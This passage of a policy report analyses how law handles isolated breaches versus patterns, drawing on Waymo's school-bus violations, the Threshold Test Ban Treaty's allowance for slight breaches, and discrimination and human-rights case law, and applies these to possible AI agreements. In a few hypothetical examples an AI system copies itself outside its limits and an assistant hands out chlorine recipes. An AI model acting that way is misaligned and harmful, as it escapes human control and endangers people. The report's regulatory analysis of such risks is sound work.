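The DMV responded much more strongly to a repeated failure. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo from all California freeways because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In one incident, three robotaxis drove into a closed section of highway near Burlingame. Waymo had already paused its freeway trips and recalled nearly 3,900 cars because of similar incidents in the spring, so the DMV was responding to a failed repair.

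Waymo points out that the recent construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also reports that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling. The DMV still barred its cars from freeways, citing an imminent hazard. The cars may continue to use ordinary streets, and they can return to freeways once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

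### The stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October on the basis of one media report of the incident. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA inferred that there had probably been other incidents, because Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week.

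The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all its buses, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. In late November, the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began, or about 1.5 times a week (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*). Five of the violations came after Waymo had sent the district a reassuring letter on 5 November. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to Michigan Public (2025).

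On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had a software fix and planned a recall. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles with the agency on 10 December. A software recall can simply be an update, and Waymo had finished installing this update in November.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a later violation, on 12 January. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. A better driving program might not have prevented this violation,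 because the error came from a person who was part of the deployment.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. Five more in about eight weeks is weak evidence of improvement, because those weeks included school holidays. If schools were open for five of them, the old pace would have produced 7.5 violations on average, and a count of five or fewer would occur about one time in four without any improvement. The update clearly hadn't solved the problem, and the Austin figures can't show whether it had helped.

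In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, to decide whether the fix was adequate. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This doesn't prove that the fix had no effect, since the cars may have met more buses after it than before. NHTSA marked the total number of violations as confidential, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

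To calculate a rate, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped bus. It requested this number for each vehicle in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo's cars in Austin illegally passed about one in 670 stopped buses if they met 1,000 a week, or one in 67 if they met 100. The agency also requested video of every incident and an explanation of the car's decisions, so it is examining both the rate and the individual acts.

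According to the same letter, a company that doesn't answer can owe up to $27,874 per violation per day, but the total for a related series of daily violations is capped at about $139 million. An AI law could similarly cap the fine for connected acts, so that the total wouldn't depend entirely on whether a court counted one attack or 700 agents.

Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026. If that account is complete, it is strong evidence of improvement in Austin. Schools were open for about 20 weeks between April and early November, and at the old rate Waymo's cars would have committed about 30 violations in that time. By the rule of three, zero violations in 20 weeks puts the rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old one. Waymo could also have achieved this record by keeping its cars away from bus routes, which would protect children equally well.

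### Can a good average excuse a repeated violation?

In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. The district's police chief told WSMV that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). Waymo has long claimed that its cars have fewer crashes than human drivers. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports the company's current claim that its technology outperforms comparable human benchmarks and drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries.

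If Waymo is right, a ban at school hours would lead some passengers to travel with human drivers instead, and some of those drivers would crash. They might also pass school buses, as the five other vehicles did on 12 January. This is a reasonable argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, but it doesn't justify leaving the fault unfixed, because Waymo can change how its cars respond to school buses and keep its low crash rate.

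A crash rate also contains very little information about the danger to these students. If all 24 violations in Austin ended without a collision, the chance of a collision per violation could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. Millions of safe miles elsewhere in the city don't lower that figure. The crash rate also combines risks to different people, and the students at the bus don't benefit from a passenger's safer ride home.

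A district police officer told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is partly unfair, because Waymo's two million miles a week match the mileage of roughly 8,000 American drivers, at about 13,000 miles a year each, and that many people would collect many tickets too. But each of those drivers would decide separately how to behave near a bus, and ticketing one would barely affect the others. Waymo's cars share their software, so the first few tickets gave the company a chance to correct all of them at once. This makes repeated violations by a fleet harder to excuse than the same number by separate drivers.

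Waymo seems to accept part of this. When it announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was proud of its safety record but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

### Which human driver?

Average crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare fairly. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found 219 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 in 2024, and 186 so far in 2026. More than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injuries, and in 82 the Waymo was standing still. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, so comparing all crashes would make robotaxis look worse than they are. Experts also warn that the comparison could favour robotaxis because they have driven only in limited conditions, while the human average includes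 icy country roads.

Waymo has also compared its cars with a human driver in a single event, a January 2026 collision in which one of them hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to the company's statement in Education Week (2026), the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and Waymo's model predicted that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. An impact at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6. But the comparison assumes that the human would have been in "this same situation". A careful driver might have been going more slowly near a school at that time of day, and NHTSA's investigation covers how the car is meant to behave in school zones.

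The safety principles made under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", which is a more demanding standard than the average driver. Suppose careless drivers cover 10% of all miles and crash five times as often per mile as careful ones. The average crash rate is then 1.4 times the careful drivers' rate. A driverless fleet with 1.2 times the careful drivers' rate would have a crash rate 14% below average but would still fall short of the UK standard.

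The Act deals with traffic violations separately. To be authorised, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This standard concerns the rate of infractions but sets no numerical limit. A single infraction gives regulators a reason to investigate but doesn't show that the car fails the test. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulators, who can order corrections, impose fines or withdraw the authorisation.

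In June 2025, the British government announced plans to let companies run pilot services without a safety driver from spring 2026 and to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Regulators will therefore have to decide what "acceptably low" means with little experience of enforcing the Act.

### Who pays when a safe fleet injures someone?

Legal scholars disagree about whether a fleet's record should also decide lawsuits. Mark Geistfeld argues in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that it largely should. He reasons that all cars with the same software are in effect one driver, so their design is best judged by how they perform across all the situations they meet. If adequate testing shows that the fleet is sufficiently safer than human-driven cars, and the manufacturer warns people about the remaining risk, a crash doesn't by itself show a defect. The manufacturer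 would still be liable if the system malfunctioned. This approach would make liability predictable, and juries wouldn't have to re-evaluate the software after every crash.

William Widen and Philip Koopman want courts to judge each crash individually. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that a computer driver owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver. If a human would have been negligent to drive past the bus, the manufacturer would be liable, however well its other cars drove that day. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin go further in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). They would require manufacturers to compensate people for injuries arising from the operation of highly automated cars, without inquiring into fault or defects.

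Suppose a fleet injures 50 people over a distance in which human drivers would have injured 100, and in 20 of the 50 cases the car did something a careful driver would not have done.

| Approach | Injuries the manufacturer pays for |
|---|---|
| Geistfeld | None, unless a car malfunctioned |
| Widen and Koopman | 20 |
| Abraham and Rabin | 50 |

Geistfeld's approach avoids discouraging a technology that has halved the number of injuries. But it leaves the 50 victims to rely on insurance, and once the manufacturer's fleet is safe enough, it gains little in court from preventing one more injury. Under Abraham and Rabin's approach, each injury prevented saves the company money, and a fleet that halves injuries should still cost less to insure than human drivers would if they had to pay for every injury.

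A repeated, specific failure is the hardest case for a test based on fleet performance. If a Waymo had hit a student in January 2026, the company would already have known about the danger for months. A court could find the fleet safer than human drivers and still find that a better rule for handling school buses was a reasonable alternative design. The fleet's record is good evidence on whether the cars should be on the road, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse compensation to a child hit by a car that illegally passed a bus.

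### How many miles are enough?

Any test based on a fleet's performance needs enough miles to measure that performance. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how many miles would be needed to measure deaths, the rarest and most serious outcome. American traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. This would take 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because a precise estimate requires many fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe before selling them by test-driving alone.

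Waymo's cars have since driven a comparable distance in commercial service. At a constant two million miles a week after July 2025, they would have reached about 240 million by late November 2026, and the growth of the fleet has probably taken them past 275 million. The Los Angeles Times describes three crashes involving Waymos during those miles, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, that killed one person each. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them.

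Three deaths in 275 million miles is a rate of 1.09 per 100 million, which happens to match the human average. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 3.2, so the fleet's true death rate could be a fifth of the average or three times as high. Excluding the three deaths because Waymo wasn't at fault would make the comparison unfair, since the national figure includes people killed in crashes that were someone else's fault. But including them is unfair to Waymo, because the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles collided, and the San Francisco crash involved at least five other vehicles.

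Injuries are more common than deaths, so a fleet's injury rate can be compared with that of human drivers much sooner. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and a fleet has half as many. Over 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 100 injury crashes and the fleet about 50, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 66. Waymo could therefore have good evidence for its claim about injuries while its death rate remains uncertain.

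The distance needed to check a specific violation depends on how often the situation arises. To show that its cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation. Driving at night or during the summer holidays adds almost no such encounters.

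## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's allowance for slight, unintended breaches

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited US and Soviet underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither side could predict exactly how powerful a test would be, so they also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The allowance did little to prevent disputes, because neither government could measure the other's tests accurately enough to tell a slight breach from compliance. In the 1980s, the US accused the Soviet Union of likely violations on evidence that was also consistent with compliance.

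### The limit and the allowance

Negotiators wrote the treaty in Moscow in five weeks, in time for a summit between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev. The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974* that they left the number blank. Ifft, the deputy head of the American team, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the Defense Department wanted a higher limit than the State Department did. At the summit, the two leaders settled on 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This was a real restriction, since the Soviet Union carried out at least 24 tests above that level between 1972 and 1976, and the US at least 13. Proposals for AI thresholds that use x% and y% instead of figures leave a similar blank, which heads of government could also fill.

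Article I of the treaty, *Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), forbids any test "having a yield exceeding 150 kilotons", so without the allowance, a single test at 151 kilotons would be a breach. But designers could predict yields only roughly. In 1954, an American device on Bikini Atoll produced 15 megatons, over twice what its designers expected, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment. Even with much better predictions, designers would need to aim below the limit. If the true yield exceeded the plan by more than 10% in only 2.5% of tests, a designer who accepted a 2.5% risk of a breach would have to plan for at most about 136 kilotons.

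The two governments addressed accidental breaches in an understanding that went to the US Senate with the treaty in July 1976. Under it, "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year would not be considered a violation". The text gives no figure for "slight" and leaves unclear whether the allowance of one or two applies to each country or to both together.

A slight breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about it. Article II also obliged both countries to answer each other's inquiries. So that each could check the other's answers, the original protocol required them to exchange the yields and locations of some earlier tests and details of the surrounding rock. But this exchange would begin only after both had ratified the treaty, which took until 1990. Ifft's history describes leaks to newspaper columnists about Soviet cheating, but no consultation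 that settled a suspected breach.

### How seismologists estimated a yield

An underground explosion compresses the rock around it and sends out seismic waves, which instruments thousands of kilometres away can record. Seismologists measure the size of a wave, correct it for distance and express it as a magnitude on a logarithmic scale. They then work out the yield from a formula of this kind:

magnitude = *a* + *b* log₁₀(yield)

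The values of *a* and *b* come from explosions of known yield. With a typical *b* of 0.75, an error of only 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 36%.

The American formula for estimating yield came from US and French tests and suited the Nevada test site. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the old, cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. If an explosion in Kazakhstan produced waves twice as large as an equal explosion in Nevada, its magnitude would be 0.3 higher. The formula would then put a lawful 100-kiloton test at about 250 kilotons, an apparent violation.

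This error always has the same direction, but others vary by chance from test to test, for example because some explosions transmit more of their energy to the rock. In the 1980s, US officials usually described the total uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate in 95% of cases. Most seismologists thought newer methods could reduce the factor to about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that calibrating the Soviet site with explosions of known yield would bring the factor close to the 1.3 already possible in Nevada.

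### One high reading and a long series

Suppose a country carries out every test at exactly 150 kilotons, and the only measurement errors are random. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, about 21% of the readings will be 200 kilotons or higher, so an accuser who treated such readings as proof of a breach would be wrong about that share of the tests. (The logarithm of the reading has a standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.96, or 0.354, which puts a reading of 200 at 0.81 standard deviations above 150.) The share falls to 8% with a factor of 1.5 and to under 2% with a factor of 1.3.

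A series of readings can prove much more, because random errors tend to cancel out.

| Number of tests, all at exactly 150 kilotons | Chance of at least one reading of 200 or more | Average reading that would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 300 |
| 5 | 69% | 205 |
| 10 | 90% | 187 |
| 20 | 99% | 175 |

The last column gives the average, calculated from logarithms, that such a country would exceed only 2.5% of the time. In 20 tests it would almost certainly produce a few alarming readings, but an average of 200 would happen by chance in only about one in 7,000 such series. An average that high would therefore be strong evidence that at least one test broke the limit, but it wouldn't show which one.

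The averages are useful only if the errors are independent. If the Nevada formula inflates every Soviet reading, averaging 20 readings doesn't remove the error, but it makes the result look more certain. Treating those readings as independent is like counting 700 AI agents that influenced each other as 700 separate trials.

Random error also helped a cheat less than it seemed to. In 1987, a Defense Department official told the Senate that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might have a yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called such statements misleading, because a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or lower. Three such tests would all be estimated that low only about once in 64,000 times. A government planning to cheat also couldn't know in advance whether the error would hide the excess or exaggerate it.

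### The American accusation

In 1976, both countries promised to observe the limit while the treaty awaited ratification, so they had a limit without the data exchange meant to make it checkable. In March 1987, the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

The Office of Technology Assessment found that, depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. Half of all tests at exactly the limit should have estimates above it, so 20 such tests would be enough to explain the ten. The same methods also put about as many American tests above the limit. This is the best argument against the accusation, because the methods gave a similar result for a country that the accuser presumably considered compliant. It doesn't prove that either country complied, and Ifft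 points out that nobody is sure how often the US exceeded the limit by accident.

The allowance should have made the accusation even harder to support. From March 1976, when the limit took effect, to May 1988, when the Office published its report, one or two breaches a year would add up to between 12 and 24. Even if all ten high readings were real, they could have been lawful, provided the breaches were small, accidental and spread over the years. The administration could have replied that a country which keeps testing right at the limit makes accidental breaches likely.

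British seismologists corrected better for the Soviet rock and estimated lower yields than their American colleagues did. The resulting "yield wars", as Ifft calls them, lasted for years before experts accepted that the British estimates were more accurate.

The Office compared the limit to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, where police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but not one above 65. By that standard, only a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons or more would indicate a likely violation. This overestimates the accuracy of the seismology of the time. With an uncertainty factor of two, a test at exactly 150 kilotons would have a 28% chance of reading 185 or more. The cut-off is much more reasonable with a factor of 1.3, which lowers that chance to 6%.

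Officials also changed how much accuracy they wanted. In 1974, they considered a factor of two at 90% confidence adequate, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 at 95%. By the late 1980s, the administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for an on-site method it favoured. An AI agreement should fix the required accuracy and confidence level before anyone has a result to defend.

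### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

In the on-site method, CORRTEX, engineers lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it moves outward, and the wave's speed indicates the yield. In August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan.

Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the yield of the Soviet test from its seismic waves alone. Their result of 113 kilotons was very close to the on-site measurements, which they took as support for earlier conclusions that the Soviet Union had complied. But for this single explosion, their uncertainty was a factor of 1.28 at 68% confidence, or about 1.6 at 95%, so the true yield could have been anywhere from 70 to 183 kilotons. The seismic estimate, though good,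 couldn't prove by itself that the test was within the limit.

Under a new protocol, each country had to announce all its tests in advance. The other could measure the yield on site for any test planned above 50 kilotons, and could inspect the site of any test planned above 35 kilotons. In each of the first five years, if a country carried out fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons, the other could still measure two of its largest tests, so a government couldn't avoid measurement just by keeping its tests small.

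Van der Vink and Paine report that the Senate unanimously consented to ratification on 25 September 1990. The treaty entered into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last test. Soviet scientists measured two American tests before the US stopped testing in 1992, but the Americans never got to measure a Soviet test under the new rules. Almost two decades later, Ifft still didn't know whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded the limit, by accident or on purpose.

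### Which breaches can end a treaty

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets general rules for treaties, defines a *material breach* as an unjustified repudiation of a treaty or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or terminate the treaty. A lesser breach can justify a protest or a proportionate response, but the treaty continues.

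The definition depends on the importance of the provision violated rather than the size of the violation. The 150-kiloton limit was the core of the test ban treaty, so on a literal reading, a single test at 151 kilotons could have given the other side a right to terminate the treaty. The understanding removed that risk by not counting a slight, unintended excess as a violation.

Many states would probably join an AI agreement, and Article 60 is stricter for treaties with many parties. The other parties can terminate the treaty or suspend it as a whole only if they all agree, though a state specially affected by the breach may suspend it between itself and the violator. One company's rare failure would therefore be unlikely to end the agreement.

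How serious a breach is also depends on the treaty's purpose. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, and the US and the Soviet Union accused each other of such leaks from underground tests. The Office of Technology Assessment considers the leaks technical violations if the treaty is an arms control measure, but material ones if it is meant to protect the environment. Similarly, an AI system that copies itself without doing damage commits a minor breach if the agreement aims to prevent damage, but a serious one if it aims to keep humans in control.

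### What an AI agreement could borrow

A yearly allowance lets governments admit that accidents happen without accepting a failure rate for all future activity. But its strictness depends on the amount of activity. The Soviet Union carried out roughly 15 tests a year, so one or two breaches would be about a tenth of its tests. For the AI provider with ten million runs a day, the same allowance would permit about one breach in two billion runs.

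The allowance would work better for new models than for individual runs. Developers can't predict exactly how capable a model will be before they train it, much as bomb designers couldn't predict a yield exactly. An agreement that limited a dangerous capability could excuse one model a year that turned out slightly over the limit, provided the developer did not release it. Testers would have to be able to measure the capability on a scale, because otherwise it is hard to say what a slight breach would be, as with a ban on self-copying.

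Making the allowance depend on intent is risky for AI, because developers rarely want their models to produce prohibited outputs and could claim that nearly every breach was unintended. The treaty's negotiators avoided a similar problem with explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. They counted every explosion at a declared weapons site as a weapons test, whatever its purpose, and put explosions elsewhere under a companion treaty. An AI agreement could likewise replace intent with something easier to check, such as whether the developer's registered forecast had predicted the breach.

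The duty to explain is the easiest part to copy, because a government can ask for an explanation before it has enough evidence to prove a breach. The data exchange has to start when the limit does, since the 14 years without one caused much of the harm under the test ban treaty. States should also calibrate their tests on each system. A grader checked only on one country's own models could overstate the failures of foreign models, much as the Nevada formula overstated Soviet yields.

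### Fewer tests, and harder to hide

Eight countries have carried out 2,055 nuclear tests since 1945, as Lendon (2026) reports in *Good news*. The AI provider with ten million runs a day completes that many runs in about 18 seconds. Governments could argue about individual nuclear tests for years, but with so many runs, an AI agreement would have to rely on samples and automatic graders for most of its evidence.

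A 150-kiloton explosion also registers on seismometers around the world, and only the government that controls the test site could have set it off. By contrast, most AI runs are recorded only in the provider's logs, and if a company has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without leaving the company any record. Users can also provoke a prohibited output to embarrass the provider.

Small nuclear tests lack some of these advantages. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment saw no convincing evidence that seismologists could reliably tell a muffled explosion below one or two kilotons from an earthquake or an industrial blast. This matters for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, an act rule that forbids every nuclear explosion but has never entered into force. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*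 (2026), President Donald Trump has accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which both deny. A limit of zero ends disputes over whether a test was slightly too large, but governments can still disagree about whether one took place. An AI agreement would have the same problem with any act that leaves no trace outside a company's own computers.

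## Isolated acts and patterns of conduct in discrimination, human rights and criminal law

The test ban treaty excused one or two slight breaches a year, but under discrimination, human rights and criminal law, even a single racist refusal to hire, beating in custody or murder is unlawful. A pattern of such acts can also allow a government to sue, make senior officials answerable, or spare victims from proving every case separately. The rules on patterns often depend on whether intent, a policy or official tolerance lies behind the acts. A model's random sampling has no clear counterpart to any of these, but a developer that knows how often its model misbehaves and does nothing about it comes close to official tolerance.

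| Area of law | What one act establishes | What a pattern adds |
|---|---|---|
| US employment discrimination | The victim can sue the employer | The government can sue over the whole system, and courts presume that other rejected applicants were victims |
| European human rights | The state has violated the victim's rights | Another state can complain before the victims have tried the national courts |
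| Crimes against humanity | Murder or another ordinary crime | An international crime, if the act was part of the attack |
| State responsibility | A breach, if the obligation forbids each act | A breach of obligations that forbid only the series, and sometimes duties for other states |

### Thirteen drivers out of 1,828

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or national origin. A person can sue over a single refusal to hire. When the government sued the trucking company T.I.M.E.-D.C., it relied on another section, which covers only a "pattern or practice" of discrimination. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court agreed that the company had regularly and purposefully treated Black and Spanish-surnamed employees less favourably than white ones.

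The company paid its long-distance drivers more than its other workers. In March 1971, 13 of these 1,828 drivers were Black or Spanish-surnamed, according to the opinion on FindLaw. That was 0.7%, compared with 9% of all employees. The company objected that the government's population figures included people who were unfit to drive trucks or lived too far away. But among the company's own drivers, 62% of white drivers had long-distance jobs, compared with 7% of the 180 minority drivers. If minority drivers had held these jobs at the same rate as white drivers, 111 of the 180 would have had them instead of 13.

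The judges took the meaning of "pattern or practice" from Senator Hubert Humphrey, who had told the Senate that it required "something more than an isolated, sporadic incident". The government therefore had to prove that discrimination was the company's "standard operating procedure". The U.S. Supreme Court repeated this test four weeks later in *Hazelwood School District et al. v. United States* (1977).

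Humphrey also called a pattern "repeated, routine, or of a generalized nature". A human employer's conduct usually fits all of these descriptions or none, but an AI service's conduct can fit one without fitting the others. The provider whose assistant gives out ten chlorine recipes a day repeats the prohibited act, yet the act is hardly its standard procedure. A legislature that borrowed the phrase would have to say whether it meant the number of acts or their share of all runs.

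Witnesses described more than 40 incidents. When Feliberto Trujillo, a loading dock worker in Denver, applied to drive long-distance, a personnel officer told him he had one strike against him because he was a Chicano. Such testimony helped show why the company had rejected people, which the percentages alone couldn't do.

Each hiring of a white driver looks lawful when examined alone, but the overall figures suggest discrimination. Between July 1965 and January 1969, the company hired hundreds of long-distance drivers, and none was Black. If 5% of suitable candidates were Black and the company filled 200 jobs without regard to race, it would hire no Black drivers about once in 28,000 times.

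### How large a gap is suspicious?

The usual statistical test comes from *Castaneda v. Partida*, another Supreme Court case of 1977. After a Texas jury convicted him of burglary, Rodrigo Partida argued that officials had kept Mexican-Americans off the county's grand juries, which decide whether to charge people. According to the opinion, also on FindLaw, 79.1% of the county's population was Mexican-American. Random selection would have put about 688 Mexican-Americans among the 870 people listed over 11 years, but the lists contained 339.

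The judges measured this gap in *standard deviations*, a standard deviation being the typical size of a chance fluctuation. For *n* random selections, each with probability *p* of picking a member of the group, it is

√(*np*(1 − *p*))

Here the standard deviation is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12 people, so the gap of 349 was about 29 standard deviations. According to a footnote, a gap of more than "two or three" standard deviations in a large sample makes random selection suspect. The choice between two and three matters because chance alone produces a result at least two standard deviations below the expected number about once in 44 times, and at least three below about once in 740 times.

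Hazelwood was a much closer case. A school district near St. Louis hired 405 teachers in the two school years after Title VII began to cover it, and 15 of them were Black. Whether that was suspiciously few depended on which teachers the district could have hired. Black teachers made up 5.7% of teachers in the surrounding county, or 15.4% if the city of St. Louis was included. The district wanted to leave out the city, which was trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black.

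With the county figure, the expected number of Black teachers is 405 × 0.057, or 23.1. The standard deviation is √(405 × 0.057 × 0.943), or 4.7, so the shortfall of 8.1 is 1.7 standard deviations.

| Black share of available teachers | Expected among 405 hires | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (county without the city) | 23 | 1.7 |
| 10% (some other districts in the county) | 41 | 4.2 |
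| 15.4% (county and city) | 62 | 6.5 |

The shortfall reaches two standard deviations at any share above about 6.1%, and three at any share above about 7.7%. The district's figures were reassuring only if the trial court left out the city almost completely. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to choose the share. An AI regulator has the same difficulty when choosing a reference distribution.

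Justice Stevens dissented because he thought the government had already proved its case. He pointed out that even the county figure tended to prove discrimination, since a shortfall that large would arise by chance only about 5% of the time. A result below two standard deviations is too weak to prove a breach, but it doesn't show that the employer was fair.

Hiring dates also mattered. The district's whole teaching staff was more than five standard deviations short of the county figure, but that staff included teachers hired before Title VII began to apply to public schools in March 1972. An authority enforcing a new AI law would similarly have to separate runs made before the law took effect from those made after.

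Judging single acts was no easier than judging the totals. The government presented the cases of 55 Black applicants whom the district had rejected. The trial court found discrimination in none of them. The appeal court found it in 16, because it used a test under which an employer must give a reason for rejecting a qualified minority applicant if the job stays open.

The rule of two or three standard deviations would work badly for rare AI behaviours. Suppose the legal limit is one event per million runs and an authority examines a million. The expected number of events and the standard deviation are both about one, so three events are two standard deviations above the expected number. A system exactly at the limit produces three or more events 8% of the time, compared with about 2% under the normal distribution on which the rule is based. It produces four or more events, the threshold for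 three standard deviations, 1.9% of the time, which is about 14 times as often as under the normal distribution. Calculating the probabilities exactly avoids this error.

Courts also restrict which period a claimant may choose. In the Fourth Circuit's *Joseph Clemmie Moultrie, Appellant, v. Joseph R. Martin, Warden, et al., Appellees* (1982), a prisoner asked the judges to focus on the 1977 grand jury, which had indicted him. That was the only year in which the same three jury commissioners served together. The judges declined because *Castaneda* requires proof over a significant period. This requirement prevents claimants from searching the records for one bad year. But in AI cases it could hide a bad model version among its better predecessors, just as it may have hidden a difference between Moultrie's three commissioners and earlier ones.

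Ruling out chance doesn't prove intent. In Castaneda, Justice Powell accepted that random selection couldn't explain the jury lists, but he thought neutral causes were more likely than deliberate discrimination, partly because three of the five jury commissioners were Mexican-American. The majority left it to the state to supply an innocent explanation. The challenge to the lists succeeded because the state never called the commissioners, who could have explained the large gap, as witnesses.

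### From the pattern back to one person

Once the government has proved a pattern, a court can order the employer to stop, keep records of its future decisions and file regular reports. The court also presumes that the employer discriminated against each minority applicant it rejected while the policy was in force. The employer then has to show a lawful reason for each rejection. People who never applied can also claim if they prove that they would have applied had there been no discrimination. The judges compared these people to someone who sees a "Whites Only" sign on the door.

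This presumption can be wrong about most of the people it helps. For the 1972–73 school year, the Hazelwood district received 2,373 applications for 282 jobs. Suppose 15.4% of the applicants, or about 365, were Black. Hiring without regard to race would have given them about 43 jobs, but they got ten. Discrimination would then have denied jobs to about 33 of the 355 rejected Black applicants, or one in 11, but all 355 could rely on the presumption.

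The presumption is still reasonable, because the employer created the uncertainty and holds most of the evidence. It would suit AI systems that screen job or loan applications, where a provider can rerun an application with only the applicant's race changed. It is less suitable for compensation claims over a rare harmful reply, since the user usually has the text and doesn't need a presumption to prove the reply exists.

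### When breaches become a practice

In 1971, British security forces in Northern Ireland hooded 14 detainees, made them stand against a wall for hours, subjected them to loud noise, and deprived them of sleep, food and drink. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment in *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), its first judgment in a case between states. The court's press release, *Judgment in the Case of Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), refers to "a practice of inhuman treatment".

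The judges defined a practice as an accumulation of identical or similar breaches that are "sufficiently numerous and inter-connected" to form a pattern or system. They added that a practice is not a violation separate from the breaches it contains. A single beating of a prisoner by an officer makes the state responsible under the European Convention on Human Rights, even if senior officials were unable to control the officer.

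Victims normally have to try the national courts first, and a state that complains on behalf of particular victims has to show that they did. This requirement doesn't apply when a state complains about a practice itself in order to stop it. Ireland submitted 228 cases, and the European Commission of Human Rights, which investigated complaints at the time, examined 16 in detail. Ireland had selected those 16, so they couldn't show how common the abuse was, but they could show that a practice existed, which was all the legal test required.

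The judges also thought it inconceivable that a state's higher authorities would be unaware of such a practice, or at least that they would be entitled to be unaware. The court's later case law, including *Georgia v. Russia (I)* (2014), requires official tolerance as well as repetition for a practice. Superiors tolerate abuse if they know of it and do nothing to punish it or prevent its repetition. A higher authority also tolerates abuse if it receives many allegations and refuses to investigate them adequately.

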